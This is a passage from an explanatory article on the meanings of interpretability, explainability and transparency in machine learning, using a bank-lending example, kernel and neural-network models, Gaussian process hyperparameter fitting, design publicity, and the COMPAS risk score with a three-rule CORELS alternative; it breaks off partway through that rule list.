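# Interpretable and Explainable Models, and the Transparency of Design and Algorithm in Machine Learning

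## What interpretable, explainable and transparent mean

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in numbers describing, for example, a patient, a borrower or a photograph, and produces a prediction or a grouping. Researchers call a model interpretable, explainable or transparent when people can understand it in some way. A person may be able to read the model itself, or somebody may have to build a second tool that describes what the model does. The words can also refer to whether people can understand why the model's makers chose the data and the kind of function, and whether anyone else could repeat their work. Regulators, standards bodies and scientists all use the three words, often with conflicting definitions, so authors may disagree about whether the same model is explainable.

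### From loan records to a loan decision

A bank that wants to automate its lending starts with data, such as the records of ten thousand past borrowers and whether each repaid. People the bank turned away are missing from the records, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Analysts turn the records into features, the measurable quantities that the model will receive, such as the number of late payments or the share of income that goes on debt. They then choose a model family, the general form of function they will consider, such as weighted sums, decision trees or neural networks. Training picks the member of that family that fits the records best. The resulting model usually produces a score, so someone must set a threshold above which the bank lends. Finally, the bank uses the model to make lending decisions, with or without a loan officer who can overrule it. The whole process,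 from the records to the use, is the pipeline.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a weighted sum of features converted into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason for that choice. Lipton also notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for higher credit lines, which makes them no better able to repay.

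Suppose the bank trains a model and rounds the results to get this scorecard. Every applicant starts with 50 points, loses 15 for each late payment in the last two years, loses 10 if debts exceed 40 per cent of income, and gains 5 if the applicant's accounts are more than five years old on average. The bank lends at 30 points or more. An applicant with one late payment, debts above the 40 per cent limit and newer accounts gets 25 points and no loan. Anyone can check that sum, but the card doesn't show why the bank set the cutoff at 30 rather than 25, why it counts late payments over two years, or whose records the bank used for training.

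Learning to predict repayment is supervised learning, because every past case carries a label, the right answer. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the task as an optimisation. Given $n$ cases with features $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$ and labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, training looks through the model family for the function $f$ with the smallest average error,

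$$\frac{L(f(\mathbf{x}_1),y_1)+\dots+L(f(\mathbf{x}_n),y_n)}{n}$$

where $L$ measures the error of a single prediction. The function that wins is the finished model. Burkart and Huber insist on keeping the finished model apart from the learning algorithm, the procedure that searches for it. This is worth holding on to. A person may understand the search perfectly and the model it found not at all, or the other way round.

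Clustering has no labels. The bank might want to sort its applicants into a handful of groups, without any record of which group each one "really" belongs to. The most familiar method is k-means, which looks for $k$ centres that lie as close as possible to the data. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, give its cost as

$$\mathrm{cost}(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{1},\dots,\boldsymbol{\mu}^{k})=\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\lVert \mathbf{x}-c(\mathbf{x})\rVert^{2}$$

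where $c(\mathbf{x})$ is whichever of the centres $\boldsymbol{\mu}^{1},\dots,\boldsymbol{\mu}^{k}$ is nearest to the point $\mathbf{x}$. Each point pays the square of its distance to its centre, and the method tries to make the total small. If four applicants owe 1, 2, 9 and 10 thousand dollars, two centres at 1.5 and 9.5 cost 4 × 0.5² = 1, while a single centre at 5.5 costs 65. Four centres would cost nothing at all, so the cost cannot settle by itself how many groups there are. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.

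It is obvious what sets groups apart when the data has one feature, but not when it has many. *Interpretable Clustering*, a survey by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024; final version in *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2026), illustrates this with loan applicants. An ordinary clustering algorithm combines age, gender, income and credit score into one objective. It may well return clearly separated groups, but the bank still cannot tell whether low credit scores or high debts define any of them.

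### Lipton's two categories

Lipton wrote his paper because researchers repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the word. He found that they used it for two separate ideas. Transparency is about how the model works, while post-hoc interpretation is about what else we can learn from the model after training, whether or not anyone understands its mechanism.

Post-hoc explanations take several forms. If the bank had trained a large neural network instead of using the scorecard, it could show a refused applicant the past borrowers whom the network treats as most similar. It could also fit a small linear model to the network's behaviour for cases close to the applicant's, or train another network to write a justification. Lipton is especially wary of written justifications, because a system that learns to produce the explanations people have given before will produce plausible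 ones that may not describe how the decision was made. He also observes that human beings are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since people give reasons for their decisions but nobody can inspect the brain processes behind those decisions. Anyone who rejects all post-hoc explanations of models therefore has to justify accepting such explanations from a loan officer.

Burkart and Huber's formulation makes one common post-hoc method precise. Write $b$ for the opaque model. A surrogate model is the function $g$, taken from a family of interpretable models, that makes this average as small as possible:

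$$\frac{L(g(\mathbf{x}_1),b(\mathbf{x}_1))+\dots+L(g(\mathbf{x}_n),b(\mathbf{x}_n))}{n}$$

This is the supervised learning problem with the true label $y_i$ replaced by the opaque model's output $b(\mathbf{x}_i)$. So $L$ now measures fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the opaque model, and a surrogate with perfect fidelity to a bad model predicts just as badly.

Lipton divides transparency into three kinds, according to which part of the system a person understands. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm, and the other two kinds concern the finished model.

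*Simulatability*, the strictest, requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The scorecard easily meets this standard. Lipton notes that the definition is ambiguous for decision trees. A tree that is twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have over a million end points, but each applicant answers only twenty questions. A person can quickly follow one decision but can't take in the whole tree, so whether the tree is simulatable depends on which of these is required.

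*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation, as "minus 15 for each late payment" does. A feature built by multiplying three others and taking a logarithm probably has no such explanation, and even a weighted sum is not decomposable if it combines a hundred such features. Lipton adds that a weight which looks meaningful may be fragile. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

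He concludes from these definitions that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, the claim for which the paper is best known. A person has limited capacity, and a model of any family can exceed it, so a high-dimensional linear model or a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For example, a linear model with 10,000 features needs 10,000 multiplications for one prediction, while a network with three inputs and two hidden units needs eight. Linear models also often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of a deep network working on raw ones, so an analyst who picks a linear model for its transparency may lose some decomposability.

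*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a test in which people tried to work out what various models would do. They simulated decision trees more successfully than logistic regression or neural networks. The experimenters found no evidence of a difference in simulatability between logistic regression and neural networks, possibly because the two were presented in very similar ways. However, people did better with logistic regression than with neural networks on "what if" questions, and more of them got both tasks right. The results partly support the informal ranking of model families by interpretability, mostly for decision trees, and suggest that a model's presentation may also matter.

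Theorists have also tried to defend the ranking using computational complexity. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer post-hoc questions about its members. By that definition, and under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, linear and tree-based models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks. This does not really contradict Lipton, because the theorem is about how the work grows across a whole class of models, while he compared individual models of particular sizes. The theorem also concerns what a computer can work out, which is at best a proxy for what a person can follow. The ranking by family can fail when models are combined. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that combining just two linear models is enough to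 make such questions intractable, unless the models are small, whereas with decision trees, combining fewer models does help.

Burkart and Huber draw a distinction that partly answers Lipton's argument. They describe some models, including linear models, trees and rules, as interpretable by nature. Others are interpretable by design, meaning that the analyst imposes a constraint to make them so. The bank could cap the number of features, for example, or require that an extra late payment never raises the score. Lipton's objection applies to the idea that trees are interpretable by nature, since nothing about a tree keeps it small, but it mostly doesn't apply to interpretability by design, since the analyst can impose the size limit he found missing. Burkart and Huber seem to partly concede his point in their formal definitions, where the example of an interpretable family is decision trees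 of depth 3, not decision trees in general.

### Rival meanings of "explainable"

Lipton used "interpretability" for both of his categories. Later authors wanted two words but disagreed on how to divide the meanings between them.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes "explainable" machine learning as building a second model, after the fact, to explain a first one that is a black box. She opposes this where the stakes are high. An interpretable model has a form constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain, and it provides its own explanation. The scorecard is therefore interpretable rather than "explainable" in her sense. Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Even a simple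 scorecard is therefore a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret.

Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), writing for natural scientists in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, distinguish interpretation from explanation differently. An interpretation presents some property of a model in terms that a human can understand, such as a list of the variables that mattered most. It becomes an explanation only when someone combines it with domain knowledge and a goal. "Why did the bank refuse this applicant?" and "Why did it refuse this applicant and accept her neighbour?" call for different explanations, even if both use the same list of variables. By this definition, an algorithm alone can hardly ever explain anything.

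These two usages lead to different classifications of the same technique. LIME, a popular tool, fits a simple linear model around a single prediction of a complicated one. In Rudin's vocabulary, that is a typical explanation. Roscher and colleagues call it an interpretation, which a scientist must still use to develop an explanation. I think the disagreement goes beyond labels only in that they want to explain different things. Rudin explicitly means an account of how the model works, while Roscher and colleagues want to use the model to explain the world.

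*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) applies a version of the same distinction to physics, tying interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its scientific content. Its example of a model that is interpretable but not explainable is a standard formula for the density of dark matter halos. Physicists know what every parameter does to the curve, but not why halos have that shape. The scorecard is similar, since anyone can read off the 15 points without learning why late payers default. The paper concludes that models that are explainable but not interpretable do not, in general, exist, whereas in Rudin's usage they are the normal case.

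In research on clustering, Hu and colleagues treat the words as synonyms because, they say, most researchers do, and they write "interpretability" throughout. Theorists who study clustering algorithms prefer "explainable" and give it the most precise definition. *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) calls a clustering explainable if its clusters match, one to one, the leaves of a small decision tree in which each question compares a single feature with a number. This definition doesn't refer to a reader, a purpose or a second model. Dasgupta and colleagues, who started this line of work, say they aim for systems that are explainable by design, which is close to what Rudin calls interpretable.

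Official documents have not settled the definitions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why it did so, including what the output means to the user. This is nearly the reverse of the physicists' scheme. NIST uses "transparency" for the extent to which information about a system is available to the people who deal with it. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) notes the inconsistent usage and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term for whatever lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Zhong's *GFGE* (October 2026) still divides the literature into three groups: those who consider interpretability a prerequisite of explainability, those who hold the reverse,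 and those who use the words interchangeably.

### The terms from here on

Lipton recommended that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability define the term first. From here on, an *interpretable model* is one whose structure a person can follow, and a *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces. "Explainable" appears only where an author uses it, or in the established name "explainable clustering". A *black box* is a model that people cannot follow because it is too complex or is kept secret.

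This is close to Rudin's usage, and it has some recent support. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance in language models, notes that separating the two terms is increasingly common. It describes interpretability as something designers typically build in, so that people can reason about a model without auxiliary tools. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also separates the terms and credits the distinction to Lipton, although he used one word for both. The distinction is practical because it is fairly easy to check whether people understand a model directly or through a second method. It is not perfectly clean, however, since Burkart and Huber argue that even an interpretable model needs some component to extract an explanation from it, if only a printout of its weights. Any family of models can also grow too large to follow,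 so "interpretable" has to describe a particular model of a particular size, with some reader in mind.

### Carrying the terms over to clustering

Lipton focused mainly on supervised learning because he wanted to examine the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep ones. Applying his terms to clustering therefore requires some justification.

In principle, a k-means clustering can be both simulatable and decomposable. A finished clustering is a list of centres, and a person can place a new applicant by calculating the distance to each by hand. With five centres and twenty features, this takes a hundred squared differences, which is tedious but possible. Each coordinate of a centre is the average of one feature over the cluster's members, so the parts have meanings too. Yet someone who has done all the arithmetic may still be unable to say why the applicant belongs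 in that group because, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, nearness to a centre can combine many features in an opaque way. Simulatability seems to guarantee less understanding here than it did for the scorecard, where the sum at least estimates something outside the model and one can ask whether a late payment deserves its 15 points.

Hu and colleagues draw a correspondence between the two fields. Models that are interpretable from the start correspond to methods that build interpretability into the clustering process, and post-hoc explanations correspond to methods that describe a partition another algorithm has already found. Hu and colleagues note that objectives and evaluation standards need to be reinterpreted. Without true labels, researchers have to rely on internal consistency, statistical significance and plausibility to domain experts.

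The lack of labels in clustering matters most for post-hoc explanations. An analyst who fits a surrogate to the bank's neural network can test both its fidelity to the network and its accuracy in predicting which borrowers repaid. When the surrogate describes an existing clustering, the analyst can test only its fidelity. A small tree might reproduce the bank's five groups of applicants exactly, but the groups might exist only because of the units used to record income.

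## Model, design and algorithm: transparency in a kernel model and a neural network

The units in which a bank records income are part of the pipeline, but nobody can tell from a finished model why such choices were made. Roscher and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that covers these choices. They call a machine learning approach transparent if its designer can describe and motivate how the model's parameters are extracted from training data and how outputs are produced for new cases. Describing a process means setting out what happens, and motivating it means giving reasons for it. Designers can often describe a process without being able to motivate it.

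Roscher and colleagues divide transparency into three kinds. Model transparency requires that someone can write down the model's structure and how it turns inputs into outputs. Design transparency concerns the reasons for the individual components. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure and how it reached a particular solution. They think complete transparency is unrealistic and expect different degrees of each kind. They illustrate the scheme with kernel methods and neural networks.

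### Predicting from similar cases

Kernel regression makes a prediction for a new case by comparing it with every past case. The kernel $k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')$ is a function that measures how similar two cases are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\alpha_1 k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}_1)+\dots+\alpha_n k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}_n)$$

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

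$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls.

Training finds the weights $\alpha_i$. In kernel ridge regression, which *Semi-Infinite Linear Regression and Its Applications* (2021) sets out, the computer looks for the function that minimises

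$$(f(\mathbf{x}_1)-y_1)^2+\dots+(f(\mathbf{x}_n)-y_n)^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$$

The squared terms measure the error on past cases. The last term penalises complicated functions, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The search may cover an infinite-dimensional space of functions, but the representer theorem guarantees that the function that minimises the total is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the past cases (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008, *Kernel methods in machine learning*). The weights are $\boldsymbol{\alpha}=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between every pair of past cases and $I$ is the identity matrix.

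Suppose the bank wants to predict its loss on an applicant from the applicant's existing debts alone. It has two past borrowers. The first owed 10 thousand dollars and cost the bank 400 dollars, and the second owed 20 thousand and cost it 1,000. With a length scale of 10 thousand and $\lambda=0.1$, the borrowers' similarity is 0.61, and their weights in the formula are −198 and 1,018. A new applicant who owes 15 thousand has a similarity of 0.8825 to each, so the predicted loss is 0.8825 × (1,018 − 198), or about 724 dollars. If the bank sets the length scale to 2 thousand instead, the applicant has little similarity to either borrower, and the predicted loss drops to 56 dollars.

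Roscher and colleagues count a kernel model as model-transparent because it is a sum of kernel functions. It is also algorithmically transparent, since for a fixed kernel and penalty the problem is convex with a single minimum, so anyone who solves it exactly gets the same function. The design is harder to justify. A designer can usually say why a linear or a nonlinear kernel suits the problem, but may have no reason for choosing the Gaussian kernel with ordinary straight-line distance. In the bank's case, nobody has said why the length scale should be 10 thousand rather than 2 thousand, although the prediction depends heavily on it.

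A similarity measure from the field can supply the missing reason for the choice of kernel. Roscher and colleagues give the example of chemists who used a kernel method to correct quantum-chemistry calculations for solar-cell materials against experimental results. The chemists compared molecules with the Tanimoto measure, an established measure of chemical similarity, and Roscher and colleagues accept this design as transparent. The chemists used the method to screen over 51,000 molecules and identified 838 as high-performing candidates.

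The bank may have to solve the problem only approximately, which makes the algorithm less transparent. With 100,000 past borrowers, the table $K$ has ten billion entries, so practitioners approximate the table, or improve the weights in small steps and stop before reaching the minimum, typically when the error on held-back cases stops falling. With the second method, called early stopping, the resulting function depends on where the steps began and when they ended, as well as on the data and the kernel.

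### The same questions for a neural network

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(A\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})+c$$

Each row of $A$ defines a hidden unit, which computes its own weighted sum of the features. The function $\phi$ then transforms each sum, for example by replacing negative values with zero, and $\mathbf{w}$ combines the results. Deeper networks repeat the weighted sums and the transformation. Because these operations can be written down explicitly, Roscher and colleagues call the network model-transparent too.

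They find the neural network's design only partly transparent. A layer that reflects knowledge of the subject is justified, but designers often choose the number of layers, their sizes and the function $\phi$ by rule of thumb. Settings like these, which are fixed before training, are called hyperparameters. The kernel model also has hyperparameters, $\ell$ and $\lambda$.

Training usually begins with random initialisation, because identical hidden units would receive identical corrections and stay identical. The computer then takes a small batch of cases, works out how to change each weight to reduce the error on that batch, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats with another batch. This procedure, stochastic gradient descent, is easy to describe, but the step and batch sizes again tend to come from rules of thumb. The error surface also has many valleys, so a second run from another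 starting point will probably end in a different network.

| Kind of transparency | Question | Kernel regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Can someone write the function down? | Yes, as a weighted sum of similarities | Yes, as layers of weighted sums |
| Design | Can the designer justify the components? | Yes for a similarity measure from the field; often no for a default Gaussian kernel | Yes for a layer based on domain knowledge; usually no for layer sizes |
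| Algorithm | Is the solution unique and reproducible? | Yes, with a fixed kernel and an exact solution | Not unique; reproducible only with the same start, batches and software |

Uniqueness and reproducibility are separate properties, though Roscher and colleagues treat them together. If the bank records the random starting weights and the order of the batches, someone else can repeat the run, apart from small rounding differences between machines. They will get the same network, but they won't learn why the bank should use it rather than one trained from another start. This matters to an applicant whom one network would accept and an equally accurate one would refuse, because the loan then depends on the random start.

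In the survey half of the paper, Roscher and colleagues apply the design criterion strictly. One of their cases is a network that tracks objects in video, whose designers built the laws of motion into the error that training minimises. Roscher and colleagues accept that part as transparent, but not the choice of a standard image network or of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, because people choose these for their good performance and not for any reason specific to the application. This seems too strict, because good performance on similar problems is a reason, often a well-tested one, and the designers can use it to "motivate" their choice in the ordinary sense. But if performance always counts, almost any choice that did well in a comparison becomes transparent, and the criterion excludes very little.

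### Whether an equation is enough

Roscher and colleagues describe their view as closely related to Lipton's, but the two views conflict over what makes a whole model transparent. Lipton requires simulatability, which a network with a million weights lacks even if its equations fit on one line. A large kernel model lacks it too, because with 100,000 past borrowers each prediction is a sum of 100,000 terms.

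The terms are also not always easy to interpret. In the example above, the first borrower cost the bank 400 dollars but has a weight of −198, so resembling that borrower *lowers* the predicted loss. The negative weight corrects for the second borrower, whose large weight would otherwise make the first borrower's predicted loss too high. A loan officer who looked only at the −198 would probably conclude that the first borrower had been profitable.

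Roscher and colleagues seem to recognise that model transparency guarantees little, since they describe the least transparent group in their survey as using a black-box approach, "or at most model-transparent". They also regard essentially all their examples as model-transparent, so the property can't distinguish between them. It is still useful in practice, because some post-hoc methods trace a prediction back through a network layer by layer and require the network's exact layout. Model transparency is best understood as a property that gives specialists something to analyse, and it is much weaker than interpretability.

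### What maximum likelihood leaves open

The arbitrary length scale seems to have a simple remedy, which is to let the data choose it. Gaussian process regression, a probabilistic version of the kernel model, makes this possible. It treats the unknown function as random, and the kernel describes how closely its values for two cases go together. Its average prediction is the same weighted sum, with the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2$, in place of $\lambda$. Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, gives the log of the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes, known as the marginal likelihood:

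$$\log p(\mathbf{y})=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}K_y^{-1}\mathbf{y}-\tfrac12\log|K_y|-\tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Here $K_y=K+\sigma^2 I$. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. Maximum likelihood chooses the hyperparameters that maximise the total. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, presents this as an automatic Occam's razor that avoids overfitting.

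Roscher and colleagues conclude that design transparency here "goes over to algorithmic transparency". This is fair for the length scale, which the designer no longer has to defend because a stated procedure produced it, but somebody still has to choose the kernel family. In TU Delft's *Empirical Bayes*, a set of course notes, the analyst picks a kernel first, and the likelihood then determines only its hyperparameters. The Gaussian kernel assumes that the function is perfectly smooth. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* that if it isn't, maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting smooth version without indicating that the kernel was a poor choice.

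The analyst could fit several kernel families and keep the one with the highest likelihood. Johnson and colleagues tested this approach. In their regression problems, the model with the best training likelihood also had the best, or close to the best, test performance. In their four classification problems, the ranking of kernels on the training data held on the test data only once, in predicting whether an electrical grid is stable. On a dataset of steel-plate faults, the kernel with the worst training loss gave the best-calibrated probabilities and was marginally the most accurate of the kernels. They advise against choosing a kernel by training loss alone.

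The analyst also has to choose which families to compare, and may have good reasons for the choice. Williams describes a model of carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii that adds kernels for a smooth trend, a periodic cycle, medium-term irregularities and noise. The likelihood can set the strength of the cycle, but the analyst decided to include one. Knowledge of the seasons justifies that decision, while no comparable knowledge supports a default kernel for the bank's losses.

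Even using likelihood is a design choice. An alternative is to leave out each case in turn and measure how well the model predicts it. Williams expects such methods to be more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong. Johnson and colleagues found the leave-one-out criterion erratic. It produced the best model on some of the larger problems, but with little data it usually gave the worst estimates of uncertainty.

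Fitting the kernel can also make the algorithm less transparent. The error surface had one lowest point when the kernel was fixed, but the likelihood can have several peaks once the hyperparameters vary too. Williams says these peaks correspond to different interpretations of the data. *Neutron Diffraction Strain Tomography* (2019) describes a typical pair, in which the same measurements could be noisy readings of a smooth function or precise readings of a rapidly varying one. In the bank's case, losses could be largely random or could depend on small differences in debt. If the likelihood is only slightly higher for one reading, the bank needs some other reason to choose between them.

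*Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) describes a further problem, ridges along which different combinations of hyperparameters have almost the same likelihood, which more data does not necessarily remove. Several peaks in the likelihood are unlikely when the model suits the data and there is little noise, so the procedure is most dependable when the designer has already chosen a suitable model.

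Johnson and colleagues' software deals with multiple peaks by trying 16 starting points by default and keeping the best result. Restarting from different points is also common with neural networks. Roscher and colleagues credit kernel models with a unique solution and a kernel that can be chosen from the data, but choosing the kernel from the data generally removes the guarantee of a unique solution. The search is still much smaller for a kernel model than for a neural network. One of Williams's examples, a robot arm with over 44,000 training cases, needs only 23 hyperparameters. When a model has only two or three, an analyst can plot the likelihood surface.

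### Other ways of dividing transparency

Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" is narrower. It requires that people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Linear models meet this standard, but deep networks do not, because their training methods work well in practice without any guarantee for the next problem. Roscher and colleagues ask how the algorithm reached a particular solution, whereas Lipton wants assurance about future ones, which would matter to a bank that retrains its model every month without human supervision. Kernel regression with a fixed kernel satisfies both definitions. If the bank fits the kernel by maximum likelihood, it can record every step of the search but generally can't prove that the next search will find the highest likelihood.

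However, convergence does not guarantee a good model. A linear model will converge just as reliably on loan records that omit everyone the bank turned away. Even in simple cases, the solution can also fail to be unique. If the bank enters income twice, once in dollars and once in thousands of dollars, infinitely many sets of weights fit a plain linear regression equally well, though they all give the same predictions.

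*Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024) sets a more basic requirement, that people can in principle retrace the computation. The result must not depend on anything outside the mathematical model, such as which of several valid machine descriptions of π the computer uses.

The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, uses a different three-way division that includes the machine. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, and structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists, for example, knew which calculation they wanted from two standard software packages, but discovered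 coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Errors can also come from outside the code, as when cosmic rays corrupt the data of balloon-borne telescopes.

Roscher and colleagues call a neural network model-transparent, but Creel says it lacks functional transparency. With the weights and an input, a person could in principle trace every unit's response and predict the output, at least for a smaller network. Creel's reason is that this person would still not know why the network classifies correctly or how much each unit contributes.

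One weakness of Creel's scheme here is that functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the finished model, which Burkart and Huber keep apart. Creel acknowledges this in a footnote and encourages users of the scheme to subdivide it. She also credits LIME with providing functional transparency, although she accepts that the original system never computes the linear model that LIME fits. This blurs Lipton's distinction between understanding a mechanism and describing its behaviour. None of her three kinds of transparency covers the reasons for design choices, either. Someone could know the bank's algorithm, code and data completely and still not know why the length scale is 10 thousand.

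Greif makes two points in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that apply to all these schemes. First, opacity depends on the person trying to understand the model, since people differ in what they know and what they need to find out. Roscher and colleagues' definition refers to the designer, so an approach can satisfy it and still be opaque to a loan officer. Second, knowing how a model works is different from knowing what it represents, a distinction close to the physicists' one between interpretable and explainable models.

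In policy writing, "algorithmic transparency" usually means public disclosure, so that the people who use, regulate or are subject to an automated system can see what influences its decisions. Public registers of government algorithms are one way to provide this. Disclosure is separate from the technical senses of transparency. A bank could publish a neural network's millions of weights without helping applicants understand its decisions, or keep a kernel model with a unique solution secret. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to keep records of the algorithm type and of how they trained, evaluated and refined the model. An organisation can keep such records without showing them to the people it makes decisions about. Applicants who know which features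 a model uses can also try to manipulate them, which is a drawback of disclosure.

### Publishing the goal and the evidence

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, try to specify what an organisation should disclose so that the public can judge whether its decisions are justified. They consider post-hoc explanations of single decisions inadequate. Telling an applicant that the bank would have approved her loan if her debts had been 5,000 dollars lower may help her apply again, but it assumes that the bank should judge people by their debts. It also can't show whether the model treats one group worse than another, because that pattern appears only across many decisions.

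They ask for four kinds of transparency. *Value transparency* means publishing the system's goal, the constraints on it, and the reasons for both. *Translation transparency* means publishing how the designers turned the goal into something measurable. *Performance transparency* means publishing how well the system met the goal and how the designers tested it. Loi and colleagues call these three together "design transparency", though Roscher and colleagues use the phrase differently. Design publicity adds *consistency transparency*, which is proof that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone.

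Their main example is a stadium considering face recognition to keep out terrorists. The goal is to prevent an attack without disrupting the event too much or treating people unfairly. To express this goal mathematically, the vendor might train the system to maximise the share of correct identifications. That treats admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and a security expert could object if the choice were stated. The vendor might define fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups, which an ethicist could dispute. The vendor would then publish the measured error rates, the source of the training pictures and the conditions in which the system works best.

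Translation can matter even when the goal seems obvious. Loi and colleagues describe an airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose. It could count customers as lost if they bring in no revenue for a year, or only if they also take no flights. The first definition includes people who still fly on free promotional tickets. No analysis of the trained model would show which definition was right, because the airline chose the definition before training began.

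Loi and colleagues build a further argument on the consistency requirement, using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of procedural justice. They hold that if an algorithm's design is justified and the organisation applies it consistently, people should accept the individual decisions as just, including those based on mistaken predictions. An exception for one person would be unfair to the others, and exceptions for everyone would defeat the algorithm's purpose. They add that technical methods can prove that an organisation followed the same rule even if the rule is too complex for anyone to understand. An organisation that retrains its model should at least announce the change and justify it by a considerable improvement.

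Design publicity covers much of what the other schemes leave out, and the bank could provide it for a kernel model or a neural network. Loi and colleagues say it serves a different purpose from explaining a model's inner workings. They require the published reasons to be open to challenge, but not necessarily persuasive. The bank could therefore publish a poor reason and change nothing, unless a regulator or someone else had the power to force it to. The argument from procedural justice seems weaker for a private lender than for the public institutions Rawls had in mind, because applicants usually have no say in the lender's rules.

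The approach also relies heavily on evidence of performance. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends computational reliabilism, which gives such evidence an even larger role. On this view, people can be justified in trusting an algorithm because it is reliable, without seeing how it works. In lending, that evidence is incomplete because the records leave out everyone the bank turned away, so the bank can't count how many people it wrongly refused.

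## The COMPAS risk score and a three-rule alternative

American courts and jails often rely on risk scores that nobody in the courtroom can check. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Northpointe, later renamed equivant, sells it to help with decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Because the company keeps part of the calculation secret, journalists and researchers have tried to work out how COMPAS produces its scores by studying records of people it has scored. Researchers have also used these records to train a three-rule model that predicts reoffending about as well.

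### What the maker publishes

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. Some come from criminal records, while others ask about the person's life, such as how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, describe the calculation as Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents it. The software combines groups of answers into subscales and adds these to two age terms, which gives a raw score. It then converts the raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. One score covers any new crime and another covers violent crime. The guide's formula for the violent score amounts to

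$$-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{violence}+w_4\,\text{vocation/education}+w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

where the last three terms are subscales. The guide doesn't give the weights $w_1,\dots,w_5$, and it lists the questions behind each subscale without explaining how the answers combine.

Critics have often described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this highly misleading, saying that most of the items assess a person's needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". The response doesn't list the six, and the formula above has five, which are two ages and three subscales. The violence subscale uses nine items, noncompliance five, and vocation and education twelve, so the violent score depends on up to 26 answers as well as the two ages. Both sides' figures are therefore defensible, but 26 seems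 the most useful for anyone who wants to check a score.

### Three rules from Broward County

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a model that people can read would predict as well as COMPAS. They used records from Broward County, Florida, on people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Their algorithm, CORELS, typically produced this list:

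1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
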